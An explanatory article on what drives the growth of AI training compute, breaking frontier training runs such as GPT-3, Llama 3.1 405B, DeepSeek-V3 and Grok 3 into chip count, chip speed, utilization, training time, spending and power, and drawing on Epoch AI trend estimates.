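# What drives the growth of AI training compute: chips, cluster size, training time and spending

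## The quantities that multiply into training compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the data. Almost all of that work is arithmetic, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform per second.

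Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest in training compute at its release. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), or a doubling every 5.2 months. That figure is based on the top five models rather than the top ten. The usual summary is "four to five times a year", but the difference between four and five becomes large as it compounds. Over six years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute about 4,100 times, and growth of 5x a year about 15,600 times.

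These rates depend on which systems are included and when the trend line starts. Epoch AI left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x a year. A trend line that starts earlier is steeper because frontier compute grew faster before 2018, at 6.7x a year according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI.

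A cruder check, comparing individual models, also supports growth of 4x to 5x a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At that growth rate, the largest model would have taken 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. By EPRI's figures, xAI's Grok 3 took twenty times as much as GPT-4 in February 2025, which is growth of a little under 5x a year. The largest known run has grown little since then. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of 5x growth would have brought that to 2.5 × 10²⁷, so either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or developers have not disclosed their size.

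All these figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Companies spend far more on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. A company's total computing could therefore grow much faster or slower than its largest run.

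### Chips, speed and time

The most direct account of a training run is physical. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write it as a product of four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

The chips are accelerators, which are processors built or adapted for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A chip's peak performance is its specified maximum FLOP/s. It depends on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits represent each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second. NVIDIA's H100, for years the standard chip for large runs, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

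No training run reaches its chips' peak performance, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Utilization is the share of peak performance that goes into useful training arithmetic. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

A hypothetical training run uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilization for 100 days. The chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, of which 8 × 10¹⁸ is useful. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three and a half times the estimate for GPT-4.

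Several common measures combine two of the four terms. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. The invented run uses 20,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or 48 million chip-hours, the same as 40,000 chips running for 1,200 hours. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a count of H100-equivalents combines the number of chips with their speed. For example, 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 make 20,000 H100-equivalents. Growth in H100-equivalents can therefore come from faster chips as well as more chips, though people often read it as growth in the number of chips alone.

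Peak performance in the formula is that of the chips used in the training run, which may be a generation behind the newest on sale. The adoption lag is the time from a chip's first volume shipments to its use in a released frontier model.

Peak performance and utilization have to refer to the same number format. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and the useful speed of each chip rises by half, from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Peak performance doubles, so utilization falls from 40% to 30%. An analyst who kept the 16-bit peak would instead report unchanged chips and a rise in utilization to 60%. Both calculations give the same compute, but the gain appears as higher peak performance in the first and higher utilization in the second. Comparisons of utilization across several years of training runs therefore need to account for number format.

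A run's compute can also be estimated from the model's size and training data, so the exercise of multiplying these four numbers isn't circular. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two for the pass that produces a prediction and four for the pass that corrects the parameters. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. The invented run would be enough to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 23 trillion tokens.

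Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by an average of about 1.4x across 23 estimates. That difference is small compared with the growth in training compute, which has been 4x a year for most of a decade, but it is at least as large as a year's growth in some of the individual factors. A breakdown of one training run into its factors is uncertain by at least this much.

### The same run in dollars

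The cost of a run gives a shorter identity, with two terms:

**training compute = amortized spending × useful FLOP per dollar**

Chips outlive the run, so the run uses up only part of their value. Amortized cost is that part, usually with energy added. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware. To get from one to the other, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, let chips lose value at the pace at which newer chips improve on them. They set this at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip at about 72% of its price after one year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately

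**value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. If each chip in the invented run cost $40,000, with its share of the servers and the network, and training began as soon as the chips were available, the acquisition cost would be $800 million and the amortized cost about $71 million before energy. By this method Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier models had grown 2.4x a year, well short of the growth in compute.

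Rental prices give a similar figure with less work. Denain and Wu assume that one GPU rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2, the invented run's 48 million chip-hours cost $96 million. Each dollar buys half an hour on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The full $96 million therefore buys 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP again.

Useful FLOP per dollar is similar to price-performance, another common measure, but not identical. Price-performance is peak performance per dollar of chip price, adjusted for inflation, and can be calculated from a specification and a price list. Useful FLOP per dollar also depends on utilization, the cost of everything around the chip, and how quickly the hardware loses value.

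Amortized spending is the number of chips times the hours they run times the cost of a chip-hour, so it already includes cluster size and training time. Listing "more spending" next to "more chips" or "longer runs" as a source of compute growth therefore counts the same growth twice. Acquisition cost includes the number of chips but not the hours they run, so when it is the measure of spending, training time must be a separate factor.

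### The same run in watts

Electricity gives a third identity:

**average power = training compute ÷ (useful FLOP per joule × seconds)**

Suppose each chip in the hypothetical run draws 1,250 watts on average, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s does 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Dividing the run's 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by that number and by 8.64 million seconds gives 25 megawatts, which matches the total for 20,000 chips at 1,250 watts each.

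For a given amount of compute, the power needed is inversely proportional to the length of the run. Over 200 days, the developer could train the model with 10,000 chips and 12.5 megawatts, using the same 60 gigawatt-hours of energy.

Published power figures often refer to peak demand, the most that the data centre could draw. EPRI uses peak demand throughout and notes that a site with a 100-megawatt peak will probably not draw that much all the time. Peak and average power grow at the same rate only while the ratio between them stays constant.

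### How growth divides among the factors

A quantity's growth factor is its value this year divided by its value last year, for example 1.4x. When compute is a product, its growth factor is the product of the growth factors of its parts. If compute is A × B, then this year's compute divided by last year's equals the same ratio for A times the same ratio for B.

Suppose that compute grows 4x in a year because developers use twice as many chips and each chip does twice as much useful work. Percentages handle this badly. The number of chips rose by 100%, the speed of each rose by 100%, and compute rose by 300%. The remaining 100% comes from the added chips running at the added speed, and it belongs to neither change alone. Logarithms get rid of the remainder, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

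**log 4 = log 2 + log 2**

Dividing both sides by log 4 gives 1 = ½ + ½, so each factor accounts for half of the growth. With more factors, or unequal ones, the rule is

**share of growth = log of one factor's growth ÷ sum of the logs of all the factors' growth**

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels. A factor that stays constant has a growth of 1x, so its logarithm and share are both zero. A factor that shrinks has a negative share.

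Epoch AI used this rule to divide up the growth in frontier compute since 2018, which it estimated at 4.17x a year in that sample. The trends for chip speed, chip quantity and training time multiply to only about 3.6x. Missing data probably explain the shortfall. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the training time for others, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures on record, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the total. The shares would add up to 100% either way, because the rule divides by the sum of the factors' logarithms rather than the logarithm of the measured total. Their sum is therefore not evidence that the list of factors is complete.

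A second hypothetical year shows how the three identities fit together. Compute again grows 4x. Developers use 1.6 times as many chips and run them 1.25 times as long. Each chip is twice as fast at the same utilization, but costs 1.25 times as much per hour and draws 1.25 times as much power.

| Identity | Growth factors | Shares of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | chips 1.6x; chip speed 2x; run length 1.25x | 34%; 50%; 16% |
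| Financial | amortized spending 2.5x; useful FLOP per dollar 1.6x | 66%; 34% |
| Electrical | average power 2x; useful FLOP per joule 1.6x; run length 1.25x | 50%; 34%; 16% |

Each row multiplies to 4x. Spending grew by a factor of 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.25, from more chips, longer use and a higher hourly cost. Useful FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25. The cost of a chip-hour multiplies spending and divides FLOP per dollar, so it cancels out of the total, but it changes the shares. Better chips account for half of the growth in the physical row and only a third in the financial row, because the financial row counts the part of the extra speed that developers paid more for as spending.

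The 66% for spending in the second row and the 34% for more chips in the first come from different breakdowns of the growth, so adding them would be a mistake. They sum to exactly 100%, which would leave nothing for better hardware. The same mistake is easy to make with published summaries. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in the compute of notable models since 2010, which it puts at 4.4x a year, to increased spending. (Notable models are a wider set than frontier models, and include highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones.) Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* names the quantity of hardware in training clusters as the likely main driver for frontier models since 2018. The periods and models differ, but both statements could be true even of identical data, because one breaks the growth down by money spent and the other by machines used.

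### Shares of growth and causes of growth

The electrical identity also works with growth factors. EPRI divides compute growth of 4x a year by 1.26x for longer runs and 1.4x for more efficient hardware, and gets power growth of 2.27x a year, close to the historical 2.2x. This works as an account of past growth, but using it as a forecast also requires assuming that compute would keep growing at 4x a year regardless of changes in run length and efficiency. EPRI warns that the factors may not be independent.

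The table gives accounting shares, which divide up growth that has already happened. These can differ greatly from causal shares. A factor's causal share is the part of the growth that would not have happened if that factor had stayed constant and everyone had adjusted to that.

Run length is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that frontier language models will reach that limit around 2027. In the second invented year, longer runs contributed 1.25x. If that contribution stopped, developers might compensate by doubling the number of chips in their clusters each year instead of multiplying it by 1.6, and compute would still grow 4x. Or they might keep cluster growth at 1.6x and accept 3.2x growth in compute. Power demand would grow 2.5x a year in the first case and 2x in the second, a large difference for anyone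 building power stations. Run length's 16% share is the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate which to expect. In its work with EPRI, Epoch AI treated this as an important uncertainty, so it published a plain extrapolation of past power growth alongside the forecast it had built from the factors.

Which case is likelier depends on why compute growth has stayed near 4x. Perhaps developers aim for a certain total and make up for a shortfall in one factor by pushing harder on another. EPRI offers some support for this view, noting that the overall rate has been stable through many changes in the industry and that larger runs need more training data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare however fast the chips are. But the limit could also be the budget or the power supply, in which case any gain in efficiency would add to total compute. EPRI also allows that a breakthrough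 in energy efficiency might speed up compute growth rather than reduce power demand, especially if electricity is limiting training, though it takes companies' existing plans for much bigger data centres as some evidence against this. The stable overall rate does little to settle the question, because it would result either from developers aiming for a target or from budgets growing steadily.

Prices and budgets raise the same difficulty. Suppose that useful FLOP per dollar doubles, and developers respond by doubling their spending because models that were too expensive are now worth training. The accounting shares are half for hardware and half for spending. But without the cheaper chips, developers would not have spent more and compute would not have grown at all, so the chips' causal share is 100%.

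Something like this may have happened to computing as a whole. The economist William Nordhaus, cited in an essay published by Epoch AI, documented that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share then stopped rising, so cheaper computing does not always attract a larger share of GDP, and the earlier rise may also have had other causes.

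Spending can also drive improvements in chips. Large orders for accelerators give manufacturers the money and motive to design better ones, so some of the growth attributed to hardware may be a consequence of spending.

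## Landmark training runs taken apart factor by factor

Enough is public about some large training runs to fill in most of the physical factors behind their compute: number of chips, peak speed, utilization and time. The table lists nine, from AlexNet, an image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, to a 2026 Microsoft model. "Est." marks a figure the developer did not publish, and a dash means there is no reliable public figure. Peak speeds are for 16-bit numbers unless the table gives another format.

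| Run | Chips | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Utilization | Days | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GTX 580 | 1.6 × 10¹² (32-bit) | – | 5 to 6 | below 2 × 10¹⁸ (est.) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100 (est.) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 20% | 15 (est.) | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2.75 × 10¹⁴ | 46% | 50 to 56 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 25,000 A100 (est.) | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 32% to 36% (est.) | 90 to 100 (est.) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (est.) |
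| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 38% to 43% | 67 (est.) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 17% (est.) | 54 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (est.) |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 100,000 H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | – | – | 4 × 10²⁶ (est.) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 100,000 or more H100 (est.) | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ (est.) |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 8,192 GB200 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 19% (est.) | 19 (est.) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ (est.) |

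AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming cards. At full speed, the cards could have done 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days, so training used no more than that. Training Grok 4 took at least 300 million times as many operations.

### How solid the figures are

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, puts the training total at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens times six operations. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports, from information OpenAI supplied, that each NVIDIA V100 chip did 2.46 × 10¹³ operations a second, or 20% of its peak. The evidence for the number of chips is much weaker. An NVIDIA press release suggested 10,000, which at that speed would need 14.8 days. The 2021 study notes that 1,000 chips for twenty weeks would have served its purpose equally well, because the carbon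 footprint is the same, but the choice greatly changes how much of the compute is attributed to cluster size and how much to training time.

Google's own figures for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, differ. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper on the chip Google used, reports that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak performance over 50 days. Jouppi and Swing (2023) give 56 days in a slide deck. Google puts utilization at 46% in its benchmark results for the chip. Both percentages can be right, because the higher one also counts calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

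The factors multiply to more than the reported total. At 46% utilization for 50 days, 6,144 chips would do 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10²⁴, about a quarter less. Interruptions, repeated steps and periods on fewer chips probably account for the gap. Reported training times are usually in calendar days, so they overstate how long a cluster trained at its quoted speed.

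OpenAI published none of this for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, described it as a sparse model, with more than a trillion parameters but only some used for each token. According to leaked figures that OpenAI has never confirmed, the run used about 25,000 A100 chips at 32% to 36% utilization. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI calculated its total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and duration, and labels it a low-precision estimate. The factors in the GPT-4 row therefore multiply to the total by construction, which is no evidence that the figures are right.

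Meta has disclosed far more about Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a useful speed per chip for each setup: 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 8,192 H100s, 4.0 × 10¹⁴ on 16,384, and 3.8 × 10¹⁴ when training on very long texts. The often-quoted 54 days is a window in which Meta counted 466 interruptions, not the length of the run. Dividing the total by 16,384 chips at 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. Meta kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time, so the run took up to about 75 calendar days, plus the extra time from stretches on fewer chips.

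Among 2026 runs, MAI-Base-1 has the fullest public record. It is the base of a reasoning model that Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes as having a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active (in use) for any one token. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 chips. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run lasted about 510 hours, of which 459 were productive.

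NVIDIA advertises a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, but the chips reach that figure only with a shortcut for skipping zeros that ordinary training doesn't use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves the figure and divides by 72 to get 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for the closely related B200. MAI-Base-1's utilization is 19% with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 21% with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵.

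Either way, each chip did about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is only 16% more than each H100 did in Meta's run, though the newer chip's peak speed is two and a half times as high. Lower utilization cancelled out most of the gain in peak speed. Part of the reason may be that Meta's model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, while chips training a sparse model spend more of their time exchanging data.

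### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B

Training compute rose 121-fold between these two models, from 3.14 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The breakdown below uses productive days for both runs, so the four factors multiply exactly to the total. Llama's utilization is its main-stage speed divided by the H100's peak. The last column repeats the calculation with the carbon study's alternative figures for GPT-3 of 1,000 chips running for 148 days.

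| Factor | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Growth | Share of growth | Share if GPT-3 ran on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 16,384 | 1.6x | 10% | 58% |
| Peak speed | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9x | 43% | 43% |
| Utilization | 19.7% | 40.4% | 2.1x | 15% | 15% |
| Days | 14.8 | 67.1 | 4.5x | 32% | −16% |

The contribution of chip count could be anything from small to dominant, depending on a number that the carbon researchers took from a press release. The combined contribution of chips and days doesn't depend on that number. Llama's run used 7.4 times as many productive chip-hours as GPT-3's, which accounts for 42% of the growth. The other 58% came from each chip doing sixteen times as much useful work per hour, mostly because of two new generations of NVIDIA chips and partly because Meta kept its chips about twice as busy.

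Hardware accounts for an unusually large share of the growth in this comparison. The two models came out 50 months apart, so compute grew only 3.2x a year, well below the frontier trend. Llama 3.1 405B was a very large run but not a record, and by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had used more than half as much compute for GPT-4 sixteen months earlier. Meta's cluster was also smaller than GPT-4's, so cluster growth accounts for less of the increase.

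### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that pre-training had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2, on 100,000 H100s, as Tom's Hardware reported. The estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes the run 19 times as large as GPT-4's.

A fourfold increase in the number of chips explains 47% of that growth. The switch from the A100 to the H100, which raised peak speed 3.2x, explains another 39%. Utilization and run length together account for the remaining factor of 1.5, or 14%.

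The public record doesn't show how much of the growth came from higher utilization and how much from longer training. At full peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take 47 days to do Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same calculation for GPT-4 gives 31 days. These figures equal utilization times training days, so that product is known for both runs at least as well as the totals are, but a higher utilization would mean fewer days. At 40% utilization, Grok 3 would have needed 117 days. That is possible but tight, since xAI had the first 100,000 chips running in early September 2024 and had finished pre-training by January. In that case, higher utilization and longer training each contributed about 7% of the growth.

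Chip count would account for more of the growth if Grok 3's total were smaller. If Grok 2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than GPT-4, then Musk's tenfold increase implies 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Compute would then have grown 14-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, with 52% of the growth from more chips, 43% from faster ones and only 5% from everything else. Chip count is the largest factor on either estimate, but only slightly ahead of chip speed. Compute growth of nearly 5x a year needed both xAI's quadrupling of the number of chips and the industry's move, over the same two years, to a chip three times as fast.

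### DeepSeek-V3, a small cluster for a strong model

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that, according to EPRI, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, or 54 days on that cluster. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for Llama.

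Meta had eight times as many chips, which accounts for 85% of that 11.6-fold difference. Its run also had about a quarter more productive days, and each chip did slightly more useful work.

The last of these is surprising, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak speed. But each H800 did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, compared with 4.0 × 10¹⁴ for Meta's H100s working in 16-bit. That is 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. Training in 8-bit may well have been faster than training the same model in 16-bit, but it did not lift DeepSeek's speed per chip above Meta's, so it can't be what made DeepSeek's run so much smaller.

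DeepSeek-V3 needed less compute than Llama mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this elevenfold difference in active parameters explains nearly all of the 11.6-fold difference in compute. The lower compute requirement is also why DeepSeek could manage with 2,048 chips. The same cluster would have needed about 627 days to do as much arithmetic as Meta did.

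Breaking a training run into chips, speed, utilization and time shows how a developer supplied a given amount of compute. It doesn't explain why the developer wanted that amount or what it got in return, because those depend on the model's design and data, which the breakdown leaves out.

### Grok 4 and the second stage of training

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is also easy to account for, because nearly all of it went into pre-training. Training the model to handle longer texts then took another 119,000 chip-hours. Post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000, less than 0.2% of the total.

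xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. In this second stage of training, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. xAI's launch slides showed the two models with equal pre-training compute. If Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP was nearly all pre-training, the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 implies about 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a fifth of the total.

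If reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of a training run's operations, it can take much more than a fifth of the chips' time. Most of the work is generating the model's attempts one token at a time, and chips doing this spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 chips to generate attempts and only 768 to update the model.

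Suppose that a developer divides 246 million H100-hours equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, with 35% utilization in the first stage and 10% in the second. Pre-training then uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning uses 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes half of the chip-hours but contributes only 22% of the compute, and it lowers average utilization for the whole run to 22.5%. That average would be lower than GPT-4's even if xAI had run its pre-training more efficiently than OpenAI did.

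Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but these estimates fit badly together. They imply 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, or 57% of the 16-bit peak. No other run in the table comes close to that, and a long stage of reinforcement learning should have lowered the average. Training in 8-bit would make this speed more plausible, since it is 29% of the 8-bit peak, but it is at least as likely that one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch AI warns that both rely heavily on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

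The number of training days is no easier to determine. Using 246 million chip-hours would take 103 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000. xAI was expanding its Colossus data centre in Memphis during this period. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the site held about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s by September 2025. EPRI notes that nobody outside the company knows how many chips were online for Grok 4. The two training stages may have used different numbers, and even different kinds, of chips.

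It is also unclear when Grok 4's training began. Its pre-training compute equals Grok 3's, which suggests that both may have started from the same pre-trained model. If so, most of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP dates from 2024 and is already included in Grok 3's total. Counting only the new work would make Grok 4 a run of around 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller than Grok 3. Counting everything would give a training period with a gap in the middle. Epoch AI excludes models fine-tuned from an earlier base from its analysis of the factors behind compute growth. This avoids double counting, but it would miss more compute as developers put more into later stages.

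Beam, an open model that the American company Reflection released in 2026, probably took more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. Reinforcement learning then used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours. Pre-training would have needed only 1.1 to 2.5 million chip-hours if Reflection used similar chips, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at the 15% to 35% utilization that Epoch AI assumes. Reinforcement learning would then have taken roughly three to seven times as many chip-hours, so a breakdown of pre-training alone would leave out most of the run's chip time. Even at 5% utilization, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, that stage would have about matched pre-training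 in FLOP.

### How the choice of runs changes the answer

Four of the models in the table allow several comparisons, and the shares vary enormously.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | More chips | Faster chips | Utilization and days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B | 121x | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B | 1.8x | −71% | 195% | −23% |
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 | 19x | 47% | 39% | 14% |
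| Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 3 | 10.5x | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The cause is mostly timing. Chip speed rises in steps, with each new generation, and not every comparison spans a step. Meta and xAI both used H100s, so faster chips contributed nothing to the tenfold rise between their models, which came out seven months apart. Between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, chip speed rose a full step but compute grew little, so the shares don't mean much. Long intervals help because they average over several steps. GPT-3 to Llama is the longest interval here, but its chip count is the least reliable.

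Measured growth also depends on which model the comparison ends with, even within one company. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which attributes this partly to market pressure to release a model quickly. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would therefore be smaller than the steep growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Uneven disclosure adds a bias that more careful arithmetic can't remove. The best-documented recent runs are well below the frontier. MAI-Base-1 used about one eightieth of Grok 4's compute, and DeepSeek-V3 and the pre-training of Beam used even less. All three are sparse models trained on modest clusters or for a short time. Figures for the largest runs come from leaks, executives' remarks and outside estimates. These most often cover the number of chips, which companies like to advertise. Analysts usually infer utilization and run length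 by dividing total compute by the other factors, so errors in the total or the chip count carry over into those estimates.

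## What records of frontier models show about each factor's growth

Epoch AI used its records of frontier models released since 2018 to fit trend lines to chip speed, the number of chips and training time. Each line runs through dozens of models, so it depends much less on any one pair of runs. The results are the main statistical evidence on how compute growth divides among these physical factors.

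Epoch AI took its database of notable models and removed those fine-tuned from an earlier base model, those outside the ten largest by training compute at release, and those published before 2018. That left 63 models. For each factor, it plotted the logarithm against publication date and fitted a straight line. A quantity that multiplies by the same number every year forms a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives its growth factor. For example, if the base-10 logarithm of the number of chips rises by 0.228 a year, the number of chips multiplies by 10 to the power 0.228, or 1.69, each year.

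Epoch AI used the bootstrap to see how much the slopes depend on which models are in the sample. It drew a new sample at random from the same models, with replacement, so some models appeared several times and others not at all. It then refitted the lines, and repeated this process 500 times. The central estimate is the median of the 500 results, and the middle 80% of them lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

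Epoch AI measured chip speed as the chip's peak performance in the number format used for training, if a paper or its code stated the format. Otherwise it assumed 16-bit arithmetic for chips that benefit from it and 32-bit for the rest, with an exception for some models published before mid-2017. The industry's move from 32-bit to 16-bit training therefore counts as an increase in chip speed, but a switch to 8-bit training counts only if the developer disclosed it. Epoch AI excluded two models from the trends for chip speed and chip count because they were trained on more than one type of chip.

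### From growth rates to shares

| Quantity | Median growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Base-10 log of median | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.149 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.228 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.185 | 33% |
| The three medians multiplied | 3.65x | – | 0.562 | 100% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | 0.620 | – |

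The three logarithms add up to 0.562, so chip speed accounts for 27% of the growth (0.149 ÷ 0.562), the number of chips for 41% (0.228 ÷ 0.562) and training time for 33% (0.185 ÷ 0.562). These shares add to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI calculates the shares in each bootstrap sample and takes the median, which is 40% for the number of chips.

At these rates, the number of chips in a run doubles every 16 months, training time every 20 months and chip speed every two years. Over six years, chips per run would grow about 23-fold, training time 13-fold and chip speed 8-fold.

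The number of chips accounts for the largest share of growth, but its lead over training time is uncertain because the two ranges overlap. If the two estimates varied independently across the bootstrap samples, training time would have the larger share in about one sample in five. Chip speed has a much narrower range, partly because it comes from specification sheets and the industry uses only a few kinds of chip at a time.

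Chip speed rises in steps, so a smooth trend line may not fit it well. Replacing the V100 with the H100 over six years works out to growth of 1.41x a year, but no developer's chips got 41% faster every year. Epoch AI therefore also fitted a model in which speed stays flat and then jumps. The annual growth rate between that model's start and end points did not differ significantly from the smooth line's slope (p = 0.79).

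### Why the three trends multiply to only 3.65x

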